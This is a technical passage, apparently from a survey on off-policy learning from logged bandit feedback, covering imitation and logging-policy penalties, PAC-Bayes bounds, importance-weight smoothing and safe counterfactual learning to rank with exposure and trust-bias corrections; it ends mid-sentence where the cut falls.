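The penalty can also show whether π0 used information that is missing from the log. Ma and colleagues demonstrate this with records of 700 kidney-stone patients. Surgery cured more patients than a less invasive puncture, both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). But doctors operated mainly on large stones, so surgery's overall cure rate was lower (78% against 83%). Without data on stone size, the policy that best imitates the doctors chooses each treatment half the time. Its divergence from the doctors' decisions is about 0.14, and a value above zero shows that something unrecorded influenced those decisions. IPS with the correct propensities estimates surgery's cure rate at 83.3%, while a regression on the treatment alone gives the misleading 78%.

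They also converted standard classification datasets into logs. On one set of handwritten digits, they ran the experiment 100 times and compared a flexible model with a restricted one that could reach only 67% accuracy even with full labels. The restricted model's best divergence from π0 was 0.60, against 0.02 for the flexible model, so it could not imitate π0 closely. For the restricted model, adding the imitation penalty to IPS improved the learned policy, as did the logarithmic lower bound. On the other datasets, such methods helped significantly only when the model could not imitate π0, which is a narrower benefit than the variance argument would suggest.

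The largest test used a public log of 21 million records from Criteo, an advertising company. The click rate was around 0.5%. One record had an importance weight of 49,000. Because of that record, the estimate for a uniformly random policy was 52.6 ± 18.7 clicks per 10,000 on the training data and 44.7 ± 2.1 on the test data. Ma and colleagues therefore clipped the weights at 500 and computed 95% intervals with a resampling method suited to heavy tails. The intervals also account for the clicks that clipping leaves out. In the table, "greedy" means always taking the policy's most probable action.

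| Policy | Clicks per 10,000 | Gain over imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 53.3 to 53.7 | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Imitation alone | 51.5 to 53.3 | – |
| POEM | 51.4 to 53.7 | -1.0 to 1.1 |
| IPS clipped at 100 | 51.9 to 54.5 | -0.6 to 1.9 |
| Lower bound with imitation penalty | 52.3 to 53.7 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Imitation alone, greedy | 53.0 to 55.1 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Lower bound with imitation penalty, greedy | 53.1 to 55.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 |

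The penalised policy was slightly better than imitation alone, but no policy's interval lies entirely above that of π0. Greedy imitation, which never used the clicks, did about as well as the greedy version of the full method. Most of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from removing randomness. The comparison with POEM is uneven because POEM used a simpler model than the others.

No model imitated Criteo's logging policy, π0, well. The lowest divergence was 0.40 with the published features and 0.35 with a more complex model, which suggests that π0 used features missing from the public data.

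### A PAC-Bayes bound from the beginning

In 2018, London and Sandler derived a similar penalty from a PAC-Bayes bound instead of an approximation to the variance. Such a bound treats a policy as a distribution Q over deterministic rules. To act, the system draws a rule h from Q and follows it. Sakhi and colleagues prove that every stochastic policy can be written this way if the set of rules is rich enough.

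The analyst fixes a distribution P over the rules, called the prior, without looking at the recorded data. The learner then uses the data to choose Q. Suppose for now that losses lie between 0 and 1, and let Δ(h) be the true average loss of rule h minus its average on n independent cases. The simplest version of the bound takes three steps:

1. For a single rule and any t > 0 fixed in advance, the average of exp(tΔ(h)) over possible samples is at most exp(t²/8n). This is the inequality behind Hoeffding's bound.
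2. P does not depend on the sample, so the same limit applies after averaging over rules drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp(tΔ)] is then at most exp(t²/8n)/γ with probability at least 1 - γ.
3. For every distribution Q, a general inequality says that E_Q[tΔ] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln E_P[exp(tΔ)].

Combining these and dividing by t gives

true loss of Q ≤ sample loss of Q + [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/γ)]/t + t/(8n)

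The random event in step 2 does not involve Q, so if it occurs, the bound holds for every Q at once. Like POEM's bound, it therefore remains valid despite the optimiser's curse.

KL(Q ‖ P) takes the place of the covering number in POEM's bound. If P is uniform over N rules and Q always uses one of them, the divergence is ln N, the usual penalty for searching N candidates. A better prior lowers the penalty for some policies. In the two-action example, the only rules are "take A" and "take B", and P can give them the same probabilities as π0 gives the actions. KL(Q ‖ P) then equals KL(π ‖ π0), which is 0.02 for "always A" and 3.9 for "always B".

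This price covers the search, and the bound must account for variance separately. London and Sandler do so through the range of the contributions. They replace any propensity below a constant τ with τ, so that each contribution lies between -1/τ and 0. They clip the propensity instead of the whole weight because a policy's estimate must equal the average of its rules' estimates. With C = KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/γ), their bound is

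L(π) ≤ L̂_τ(π) + √(2 (L̂_τ(π) + 1/τ) C / (τ(n - 1))) + 2C / (τ(n - 1))

The bound is loose because it relies on the range. With τ = 0.02 in the two-action example, reducing the margin to 0.1 at 95% confidence would require over nine million records, even for π0 itself, whose KL penalty is zero. POEM's bound uses the sample variance and reaches the same margin with under 120,000 records, even with a thousand candidate policies.

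### From a prior to a squared distance

London and Sandler use the bound to decide what to penalise. Their softmax policies have random parameters drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The prior is a normal distribution centred on the logging policy's parameters, μ0. This choice is legitimate because the operators fixed μ0 before they collected the log.

For one parameter and equal variances, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

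[(θ - μ0)² - (θ - μ)²] / (2σ²)

When θ comes from the learned distribution, the first square averages σ² + (μ - μ0)² and the second averages σ². The KL divergence is the difference between these averages divided by 2σ², or (μ - μ0)²/(2σ²). With many parameters, the squared differences add up to ‖μ - μ0‖². If the prior has its own variance σ0² ≥ σ², the divergence is at most ‖μ - μ0‖²/(2σ0²) plus a term that depends only on the variances and the number of parameters.

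The square root in the bound is at most the average of two simpler terms, which leaves a simple objective:

minimise L̂_τ(π) + λ‖μ - μ0‖²

London and Sandler call the penalty "logging policy regularisation". The standard L2 penalty, λ‖μ‖², corresponds to a prior centred on zero, and a softmax policy with all parameters at zero is uniformly random. In the two-action example, a strong L2 penalty would push the policy towards taking B half the time, which has a true loss of -0.40. A strong penalty on the distance from μ0 would return the policy to π0, which has a true loss of -0.496.

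Distance between parameters is only a proxy for distance between policies. Adding the same number to every action's score can change the parameters but leaves a softmax policy unchanged. A small parameter distance does, however, guarantee similar behaviour. London and Sandler show that, for softmax policies, KL(π0 ‖ π) in any context is at most 2B‖μ - μ0‖, where B here is the largest length of a feature vector.

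They also derived a convex version by replacing the policy's probability in the IPS estimate with its logarithm. It resembles the lower bound of Ma and colleagues but still divides each reward by its propensity. Because of this division, it takes B 67% of the time on the two-action log with no penalty, compared with 3.9% for the version without propensities. If B truly succeeded 90% of the time, a large log would lead it to take B about 64% of the time.

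### Comparison with L2 and variance penalties

London and Sandler compared the penalties on two image datasets, in the same experiments that gave mixed results for POEM. For each image, the log recorded one label sampled from π0 and whether that label was correct. The table gives the probability of choosing the correct label on test images, averaged over ten runs. A "learned" centre is an estimate of μ0 from the log.

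| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| IPS with L2 penalty | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| POEM with L2 penalty | 0.805 | 0.349 |
| IPS with distance penalty | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Convex version with distance penalty | 0.798 | 0.614 |
| IPS, learned centre | 0.795 | 0.546 |
| Convex version, learned centre | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, POEM's small lead over the distance penalty was not statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, the distance penalty raised IPS from 0.348 to 0.555, while POEM did worse than π0. POEM also took 25% longer to train on Fashion-MNIST because it makes an extra pass through the log.

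The distance penalty did better than L2 at every λ from 0.000001 to 1, but this advantage depended on having a good prior. When the experimenters made π0 more random, the advantage shrank, and it disappeared once π0 was uniform. With a π0 worse than uniform, the distance penalty did worse than L2. An operator can check for that case in advance by using the log to estimate the rewards of π0 and the uniform policy directly.

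The CIFAR-100 result mixes the effect of the new penalty with the effect of the information in its centre, μ0. That information comes from 1,000 fully labelled images, and POEM received it only through the logged actions and propensities. London and Sandler did not test POEM with the new penalty added, so the table can't show how much a variance term would still contribute once the learner has a good centre.

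### When the logging policy is unknown

When π0's parameters are no longer available, or the new policy uses different features, London and Sandler estimate the centre by fitting a softmax policy to the logged actions, ignoring the rewards. They then train the new policy with a penalty on its distance from the fitted parameters. The fit uses the same imitation objective that Ma and colleagues use for logs without propensities, plus an L2 penalty.

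The prior must still not depend on the data, so the proof centres it on the average of the fitted parameters over all possible logs, which is a fixed quantity even though nobody can compute it. The L2 penalty makes the fit stable, so changing one record moves the fitted parameters only slightly, and on a large log they are probably close to that average. The bound accounts for the remaining gap by adding to the distance a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

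The last two rows of the table show almost no loss from estimating the centre, which suggests that the logged actions contained most of the information about π0 that the learner needed. But this is an easy case, because π0 was itself a softmax policy with the same features. The Criteo log shows that imitation can fail when π0 used other information. The method still needs recorded propensities for the IPS estimate, and London and Sandler offer no guarantee for estimated ones.

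### Certifying an improvement over π0

Tuning λ costs London and Sandler's objective its guarantee, as it did POEM's. Sakhi and colleagues, in 2022, proposed to minimise the bound itself. If U(π) is an upper bound on the true loss that holds for all policies at once, they define the guaranteed improvement as

L(π0) - U(π)

The log gives an estimate of L(π0) whose error shrinks like 1/√n. The learner finds the policy with the lowest U(π), and the operators deploy it only if its guaranteed improvement is positive. Otherwise, they keep π0 and collect more data. A strict certificate should also subtract a margin from the guaranteed improvement to account for the error in L(π0). The procedure needs no validation set and, with high probability, never replaces π0 with a worse policy.

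The procedure can recommend a change only if the bound is tight enough. Sakhi and colleagues first tightened London and Sandler's bound slightly, which reduces the nine million records in the two-action example to just under six million. They then derived new bounds, proved that these were tighter, and reported that they could certify improvements in practical scenarios. The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, also from 2022, adds some independent support. In its experiments, an offline PAC-Bayes method trained randomised neural-network policies that earned competitive rewards and had guarantees tight enough to be informative.

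### Smoothing the weights

The bounds above still contain 1/τ, so they become infinite without propensity clipping, but clipping discards information. Aouali gives an example with 100 actions and no contexts. The first action succeeds 10% of the time, and each later one succeeds 0.1 percentage points less often. π0 takes action 50 in 95% of decisions and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions. With 50,000 records and weights clipped at 100, the first action's estimated success rate falls from 10% to about 0.5%, because its weight before clipping is 1,980. Action 50 keeps its true rate of 5.1%, so a learner choosing among single actions stays with it.

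Aouali and co-authors introduced exponential smoothing in 2023. It raises the propensity to a power α between 0 and 1, which shrinks large weights without making them all equal. With α = 0.94, the best action in the example scores 6.3% on average and ranks above action 50. The table lists this and other corrections that Aouali compares.

| Correction | Corrected weight | Setting that gives plain IPS |
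|---|---|---|
| Clipped propensity | π / max(π0, τ) | τ = 0 |
| Exponential smoothing | π / π0^α | α = 1 |
| Implicit exploration | π / (π0 + γ) | γ = 0 |
| Harmonic | w / ((1 - λ)w + λ) | λ = 1 |

Smoothing alone does not make a learner cautious enough. In the two-action log with two lucky successes, α = 0.94 still gives "always B" a score of -0.79, ahead of "always A" at -0.50. Aouali therefore combines it with a PAC-Bayes bound. After choosing the best value of a free constant, the margin has the form

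√(K₁/2n) + bias from smoothing + √(2K₂V/n)

K₁ and K₂ are KL(Q ‖ P) plus logarithmic terms, and V measures the size of the corrected weights. The last term multiplies the price of searching by a quantity that behaves like d2, which joins the two kinds of penalty. There is no factor of 1/τ, and the bound covers plain IPS as well. (The theorem fixes the free constant in advance, so using the best value needs an extension, which Aouali proves for a limited range.)

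The bound is also two-sided, so it limits how far the estimate can be above or below the truth. A one-sided bound is little evidence that the estimate is good, since an estimate of 0 for every policy would always be a valid upper bound on losses between -1 and 0.

V is larger than it should be because the proof produces π where the true second moment has π². For plain IPS, one part of V equals the number of actions even when the new policy is π0. With a thousand actions, the bound would treat the logging policy's own estimate as very noisy, even though all its weights are 1.

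Two-sided bounds can also be loose because they treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although the errors of corrected IPS estimates are not symmetric. In 2024, Aouali, Sakhi and others addressed this with logarithmic smoothing, which replaces each contribution u = wδ with -ln(1 - λu)/λ. Small contributions hardly change, while large ones grow only logarithmically. With λ = 0.1 in the two-action log, each lucky success counts as -17.9 instead of -50, and "always B" scores -0.36 against -0.48 for "always A". Aouali reports that this gives much tighter guarantees than the two-sided bound.

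### When the choice of correction matters

Aouali first compared exponential smoothing trained with its own bound to clipping trained with the bounds of London and Sandler and of Sakhi and colleagues. The logs were made from four image datasets, with logging policies ranging from uniformly random to well trained. Smoothing performed clearly better except when the logging policy π0 was close to uniform. But the two corrections were trained with different bounds, so the improvement could have come from the correction or the bound.

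Two further experiments separated the effect of the bound from that of the correction. When every method used clipping and only the bounds differed, Aouali's bound still did best over most of the range of logging policies. When every method used the same bound and only the corrections differed, clipping, exponential smoothing and implicit exploration did about equally well, and the harmonic correction did worse. A simpler objective with tuned penalties on bias, variance and distance from μ0 did better than the bound, and with that objective exponential smoothing did slightly better than the other corrections. Most of the original advantage therefore came from the objective rather than the smoothing.

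The strength of the correction matters more when π0 is poor. Averaged over the weaker logging policies, exponential smoothing did best with α near 0.7. With good logging policies, α near 1 also worked well, so plain IPS with a suitable bound needed little or no correction. With up to a million actions, exponential smoothing was only modestly better than other corrections. The simpler objectives that beat IPS at that scale are weighted log-likelihoods, which are easier to optimise because they are concave for common policy classes. The cross-entropy objective of Ma and colleagues has the same advantage for softmax policies. With that many actions, ease of optimisation may matter more than how closely the penalty approximates a variance.

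## Search ranking: penalising a change in exposure

When a search engine answers a query, its action is an entire ranked list. There are so many possible lists that a new policy will rarely repeat one from the log, so a penalty on action probabilities treats nearly every new policy as very far from the logging policy, π0. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, instead compare policies by exposure, the probability that a user examines a document given where the policy places it. Their penalty uses the same second-order divergence as VRCRM, but they compute it from exposure.

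### Learning to rank from clicks

Learning to rank means training a system to order candidate documents for each query. The traditional training data are relevance grades from human judges, which are slow and expensive to collect. Clicks are cheap, but they depend heavily on each document's position on the page, an effect called position bias.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separated position from relevance with a simple model. A user examines the document at rank k with probability p_k, which depends only on the rank, and clicks on it if it is also relevant:

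P(click on d at rank k) = p_k · P(d is relevant)

Suppose users always examine rank 1 but examine rank 5 only 4% of the time. A document at rank 1 that 20% of users find relevant is clicked in 20% of searches. A better document at rank 5, relevant to 30% of users, is clicked in only 1.2% of searches. Dividing each click rate by the examination probability p_k recovers the 20% and the 30%.

This is inverse propensity scoring with the chance of examination as the propensity. The randomness comes from which results users examine, so the engine can show the same ranking every time, whereas in the earlier cases π0 had to choose its actions at random. Only clicks contribute to the estimate, so nobody has to decide whether an unclicked document was irrelevant or overlooked. Joachims and colleagues estimated p_k with a small pilot experiment in which the engine randomly swapped documents from different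 ranks into the top position.

The method fails when the page shows only the first few results, because an omitted document has no chance of a click. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, solved this by using the document's exposure under π0, written ρ0(d), which is its examination probability averaged over all the rankings that π0 might display. If π0 places a document at rank 5 in one search out of ten and omits it from the rest, its exposure is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, so each click on it gets a weight of 1/0.004 = 250. Dividing its clicks by 0.04 alone would put its relevance at a tenth of the true value. The corrected estimate is unbiased as long as every relevant document has some chance of appearing where users might look, which is the ranking version of the support condition.

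With ρ(d) for a document's exposure under the new policy, the utility to maximise is the expected number of clicks per search:

U(π) = E_q Σ_d ρ(d) · P(d is relevant to query q)

Exposure-based IPS estimates it from N logged searches:

Û(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d [ρ(d) / ρ0(d)] cᵢ(d)

Here cᵢ(d) is 1 if the user clicked on document d in search i, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a click on d is ρ0(d) times the relevance of d. The weight replaces ρ0(d) with ρ(d), so the estimate averages to U(π).

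### Why a whole ranking makes a poor action

A page that shows 5 of 20 candidates has 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible rankings. Suppose π0 picks one uniformly at random and the new policy always shows the same ranking. Ordinary IPS gives a weight of 1.86 million to any search in which π0 showed that ranking, and zero to all others. The second-order divergence, d2, is also 1.86 million. A log of a million searches would more likely than not contain no search with that ranking.

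*Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) explains that the amount of data IPS needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. No estimator can avoid this in the worst case without an assumption about how the reward depends on the list. The paper assumes that a page's value is the sum of separate contributions from each document in its position. Its estimator then needs an amount of data roughly proportional to the list length times the number of candidates, even if the log has only one score for the whole page. Exposure-based IPS requires a more detailed log, with a click record for each document, and a model of how users examine a page. The exponential variance of whole-list weights is still a problem in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024), which reduces it by computing weights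 on a simplified representation of the list.

Comparing whole rankings also ignores how similar they are. Suppose π0 always shows documents A, B, C, D and E in that order. Most users would hardly notice if a new policy always swapped D and E at the bottom of the page. But that policy never produces the same ranking as π0, so its d2 is infinite, as is that of a policy that reverses the entire list.

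### Treating exposure as a distribution

The divergence d2 compares probability distributions, but exposures do not add up to 1, because a user may examine several documents in one search. Their sum, Z, is the same for every policy, since it is just the sum of p_k over the displayed ranks. Dividing each exposure by Z gives ρ′(d), the document's share of the attention. The exposure divergence is then

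d2(ρ‖ρ0) = E_q Σ_d ρ′(d)² / ρ0′(d)

Z cancels in the ratio ρ′/ρ0′, so this ratio is the same importance weight as in the IPS estimate. If the chance of examination is inversely proportional to the square of the rank, this divergence is about 10 instead of 1.86 million in the earlier example with 20 candidates and a uniformly random π0.

The table uses the same examination probabilities, which Gupta and colleagues used in their experiments: 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25, with Z = 1.46. The logging policy always shows the documents in the order A, B, C, D, E. When a new ranking moves one document, the others shift to make room.

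| Change to π0's ranking | Exposure divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| E moves from fifth to fourth | 1.01 |
| E moves from fifth to third | 1.11 |
| E moves from fifth to second | 1.83 |
| E moves from fifth to first | 17.2 |
| A moves from first to fifth | 3.3 |
| The whole list is reversed | 17.9 |

The divergence between whole rankings would be infinite in every row but the first. The exposure divergence distinguishes small changes from large ones, and promotions from demotions. Moving E to the top increases it far more than moving A to the bottom, because users have rarely examined E, so each click on it has a large weight. The exposure divergence is still infinite if the new policy gives any exposure to a document that π0 never displays.

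### From the divergence to a lower bound

The proof that this divergence limits the variance of the estimate takes four steps:

1. Fix a query and treat clicks on different documents as independent. The variance of one search's contribution is then the sum of the variances of [ρ(d)/ρ0(d)] c(d).
2. No variance exceeds the corresponding mean square. Since c(d) is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the mean square is (ρ/ρ0)² · ρ0 · P(d is relevant).
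3. Relevance is at most 1, so this is at most ρ²/ρ0, which equals Z · ρ′²/ρ0′.
4. Summing over documents, averaging over queries and dividing by N gives Var[Û(π)] ≤ Z · d2(ρ‖ρ0) / N.

Cantelli's inequality turns a variance into a confidence bound. It says that a random quantity exceeds its mean by λ or more with probability at most Var/(Var + λ²). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives √(Var · (1 - δ)/δ). With probability at least 1 - δ, therefore,

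U(π) ≥ Û(π) - √( (Z/N) · ((1 - δ)/δ) · d2(ρ‖ρ0) )

The learner chooses the policy that maximises the right-hand side. Unlike the Bernstein bound behind VRCRM, this one holds without a limit on the largest weight, but the coefficient √((1 - δ)/δ) grows quickly as δ shrinks. It is 4.4 at 95% confidence and 316 at 99.999%, whereas the coefficient in the main term of Bernstein's bound rises only from 2.4 to 4.8.

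The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. At 95% confidence and with Z = 1.46, the penalty on π0 itself is 0.26 clicks per search for a log of 400 searches, and 0.005 for a log of a million. The learner therefore stays near π0 when the log is small, and behaves almost like plain exposure-based IPS when the log is large.

Gupta and colleagues train a Plackett–Luce policy, in which a neural network gives each document a score. The policy fills the page from the top by drawing documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. To follow the gradient of the penalty, the learner samples rankings from the current policy and charges each one

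Σ_k p_k · ρ(d_k)/ρ0(d_k)

where d_k is the document at rank k. A ranking has a high cost if it gives prominent places to documents that already receive much more attention than they did under π0. The calculation involves sums over documents rather than over rankings, so it remains feasible with many candidates.

### A log with one click

Gupta and colleagues compare the two penalties on a log with a single click. Without a penalty, IPS always puts the clicked document first. With a penalty on whole rankings, the best policy shows π0's ranking 90% of the time and the IPS ranking the other 10%. It can only mix the two because the penalty doesn't measure how similar two rankings are. With the exposure penalty, the policy shows a single ranking, which mostly follows π0 but places the clicked document slightly higher.

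How far the document moves depends on the evidence. Suppose π0 always ranks the documents A to E in that order, as in the table, and the only click in the log is on E. At 95% confidence, the best fixed ranking puts E first if the log has one search, third if it has ten, and fourth if it has a hundred. If it has a thousand, E stays in fifth place.

The exposure penalty still allows mixtures because it depends only on average exposure. With one click in ten searches, a policy that puts E first 9.5% of the time and otherwise shows π0's ranking achieves a better objective value than any fixed ranking. An operator who wants every user to see a small change, rather than a few users to see a drastic one, would need to add that requirement separately.

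### Gaps in the guarantee

Gupta and colleagues write that rankings optimised with this bound are guaranteed, with high confidence, "to never deteriorate the user experience", but the proof supports a much weaker guarantee.

Like the Bernstein bound behind VRCRM, Cantelli's inequality holds only for a policy fixed in advance, not one that the learner selected using the log. Covering a thousand candidates at once would require a δ of 0.00005 for each, which raises the coefficient from 4.4 to 141. The same change raises Bernstein's coefficient only from 2.4 to 4.5, so Cantelli's inequality is a poor starting point for a method that searches over many policies. The policies a neural network can represent also don't form a finite list, and the paper gives no substitute for the covering number in POEM's bound.

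The 2023 proof also includes only the variance within each query. Even if the estimate were exact for every query, it would still vary with which queries entered the log. Gupta's doctoral thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, acknowledges the oversight in a footnote and adds 1/N to the variance bound. This lowers the bound on utility by a further √((1 - δ)/(δN)) for every policy, so the guarantee is weaker but the training objective and the experiments are unaffected. The thesis justifies the correction by assuming that utility never exceeds 1. Expected clicks could reach 1.46 with the examination probabilities in the table, but a quantity between 0 and 1.46 has a variance of at most 0.54, so adding 1/N is still enough.

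Another problem is that the first step treats clicks on different documents as independent, which they are not if π0 chooses its rankings at random, because some documents may tend to appear together. Suppose a page has two places and users examine each one half the time. The logging policy shows A and B together in 10% of searches, and C and D in the rest. The new policy always shows A and B, and all four documents are relevant to everyone. Each click on A or B has a weight of 10. The bound on the variance of one search's contribution is 10, or 11 with the thesis's correction, but the true variance is 14, because large contributions from A and B often occur in the same search.

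Multiplying the bound by 1 + Z would correct it, provided examinations are independent once the ranking is fixed. The larger bound would also cover the variation between queries. With Z = 1.46, the penalty would be 57% larger, which has the same effect on training as choosing a smaller δ.

As with POEM, even if the lower bound held for every candidate policy, the chosen policy would not be guaranteed to beat π0. When the log is small, π0's lower bound can be well below its true utility, so a policy can have a higher lower bound than π0 and still perform worse.

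### Experiments on three ranking datasets

Gupta and colleagues simulated clicks on three public datasets, Yahoo! Webscope, MSLR-WEB30k and Istella, in which human judges had graded documents from 0 to 4. They trained π0 on 3% of the judgments and displayed five documents per search. The chance that a user found a document relevant rose only from 20% for grade 0 to 30% for grade 4, so at any rank the best documents received 1.5 times as many clicks as the worst. The learner had no access to π0 and estimated each document's exposure from the ranks at which it had appeared.

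The experimenters measured quality by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG divides each document's relevance score by log₂(rank + 1), sums the results, and divides the sum by that of the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows NDCG@5, which counts only the top five places, averaged over ten runs. The "full labels" model was trained on the human judgments, and the "raw clicks" model was trained on clicks with no correction.

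| Method | Yahoo, N = 400 | Yahoo, N = 10⁹ | MSLR, N = 400 | MSLR, N = 10⁹ | Istella, N = 400 | Istella, N = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| Full labels | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Raw clicks | 0.652 | 0.695 | 0.353 | 0.448 | 0.583 | 0.661 |
| Whole-ranking IPS | 0.656 | 0.701 | 0.359 | 0.448 | 0.578 | 0.671 |
| Whole-ranking penalty | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.359 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.672 |
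| Exposure IPS | 0.659 | 0.730 | 0.389 | 0.481 | 0.576 | 0.706 |
| Exposure penalty | 0.677 | 0.730 | 0.434 | 0.480 | 0.635 | 0.706 |

With 400 logged searches, every method except the exposure penalty produced a ranking clearly worse than π0. The exposure penalty only matched π0, so an operator with such a small log would have done equally well by keeping π0.

With the exposure penalty, operators don't need to know in advance how much data is enough. The penalty reached π0's performance after about 125 searches on Yahoo, 350 on MSLR and 400 on Istella, while exposure IPS needed about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000. With 40 million searches or more, the two methods had nearly identical scores, with no statistically significant differences. The penalty thus prevented early losses without visibly reducing performance later on.

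On Yahoo and MSLR, both exposure methods scored slightly higher than the model trained on full labels, so that model's score is a reference point, not an upper limit. Whole-ranking IPS still scored well below that model after a billion searches.

### What the penalty was correcting

The paper attributes the poor early results of exposure IPS to high variance from small propensities. Very large weights cannot be the reason at N = 400, because the experimenters clipped propensities from below at 10/√N, which is 0.5 for 400 searches, so no weight exceeds 2. Exposure IPS then differs little from training on raw clicks, and the two scored similarly on Yahoo and Istella. The more basic problem is too little data, since 400 searches produce fewer than 180 clicks on average, many of them on irrelevant documents.

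The penalty probably helped mainly by keeping the learner close to a policy that already contained useful information. London and Sandler's distance penalty had the same advantage, because their π0 came from labelled images. Here π0 came from human judgments, which the other click-based methods could use only indirectly, through the rankings π0 had displayed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when π0 is poor, and the exposure penalty would keep the learner just as close to it.

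The formal guarantee contributed almost nothing to the result at N = 400. In the simulation, any list of five documents earns between 0.29 and 0.44 clicks per search. If the estimate for π0 is accurate, its lower bound at 95% confidence is at most 0.18, and below zero with the thesis's correction, so even the worst possible ranking exceeds it. The guarantee also concerns expected clicks, whereas the experiments measured NDCG, which gives more weight to the lower ranks than expected clicks do.

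### Why the whole-ranking penalty made things worse

On Istella, adding the whole-ranking penalty to whole-ranking IPS reduced NDCG@5 from 0.578 to 0.449 at N = 400. Lowering δ to strengthen the penalty reduced performance further, although this should bring the new policy closer to π0. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the estimated propensities caused this. With few searches per query, the log contains only a handful of the rankings that π0 might have shown. The penalty therefore made the learner copy those rankings and added sampling noise to the noise of IPS.

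This explanation is incomplete, because the observed rankings came from π0 and were on average as good as π0. A learner that copied them successfully should have scored close to 0.635 on similar queries, not 0.449. The penalty may have rewarded the learner for avoiding the logged rankings. Summing a divergence over millions of rankings is impractical, so it has to be estimated from a sample. If the sample consists of logged rankings, a policy can reduce its estimated divergence to zero by giving those rankings no probability, as in the three-action example with VRCRM's penalty. A stronger penalty would then push the learner further from π0's rankings, which fits the observed trend. The paper does not test either explanation.

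The exposure penalty was much less sensitive to δ. With δ = 0.1, it performed almost like exposure IPS, and smaller values kept the policy closer to π0. Results for 0.0001 and 0.00001 were nearly the same, and even the smallest value did no visible harm. Given the gaps in the proof, δ is better understood as a setting for the strength of the penalty than as a confidence level, though the smallest value nominally corresponds to 99.999% confidence.

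A later experiment on the same datasets supports this reading. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) extends the penalty to a doubly robust estimator and to users who click on irrelevant results because they trust the top of the page. Its main experiments set δ to 0.95, so the bound was guaranteed to hold with a probability of only 5%. The penalised method nevertheless reached π0's performance within about 500 searches on all three datasets, while the same estimator without a penalty did much worse than π0 on logs of fewer than 100,000 searches. However, when simulated users clicked in the opposite way to its click model, the penalised method's performance collapsed as the log grew.

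## Proximal ranking policy optimisation: limiting change without a model of users

The exposure penalty protects against variance but relies on the estimate being right on average, which depends on the click model, the formula that links clicks to relevance. If users don't behave as the model describes, the estimate converges to a wrong value as the log grows. The penalty shrinks at the same time, so it no longer prevents the learner from choosing a wrong ranking.

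Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke responded in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) by extending the penalty to a more realistic click model and a better estimator. They also proposed proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), which stops rewarding the learner for moving a document once its prominence has changed by a set factor. PRPO has no penalty term, and they call it "unconditionally" safe because it makes no assumptions about users.

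### Trust bias

In the earlier click model, users never click on irrelevant documents. Real users often click on the top results because they trust the search engine to have put good ones there. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes this trust bias with two numbers for each rank:

P(click on d at rank k) = α_k · P(d is relevant) + β_k

β_k is the chance of a click on an irrelevant document, and α_k is how much relevance adds to that chance. If every β_k is zero, this is the earlier model. The table shows the values in Gupta's experiments, which come from earlier measurements.

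| Rank | α_k | Click rate if irrelevant (β_k) | Click rate if relevant (α_k + β_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Suppose π0 always puts an irrelevant document first and puts a document that half of users find relevant fifth. Users click on the irrelevant document in 65% of searches and on the other in 34%. Dividing these rates by the last column, as exposure-based IPS would, gives estimated relevances of 65% and 57%, so the irrelevant document stays on top no matter how large the log is. The 2020 correction subtracts β_k from each click record and then divides by α_k, which recovers the true values, 0% and 50%.

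*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) notes that the corrected estimate is unbiased only if the parameters are correct. If the operators had set β₁ to 0.55 instead of 0.65, the irrelevant document would appear 29% relevant, however large the log was. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) analyses such errors.

The correction can also produce negative estimates. At rank 1, a click counts as (1 - 0.65)/0.35 = 1, and no click counts as -0.65/0.35 = -1.86. The average of these values over a few searches can easily be negative, even though relevance is a probability.

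### The doubly robust estimator and its penalty

*Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2022) combines this kind of correction with a regression model that predicts each document's relevance, R̂(d). Ordinary doubly robust estimators need to know which action the system took. Here they would need to know whether a user examined a document, which logs don't record, so Oosterhuis used the average effect of examination at each rank instead.

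Let ω(d) be the document's weight, the average of α_k + β_k over the rankings that the new policy displays. Let ρ0(d) be the average of α_k under π0. The estimate of utility, which here means expected clicks on relevant documents, is

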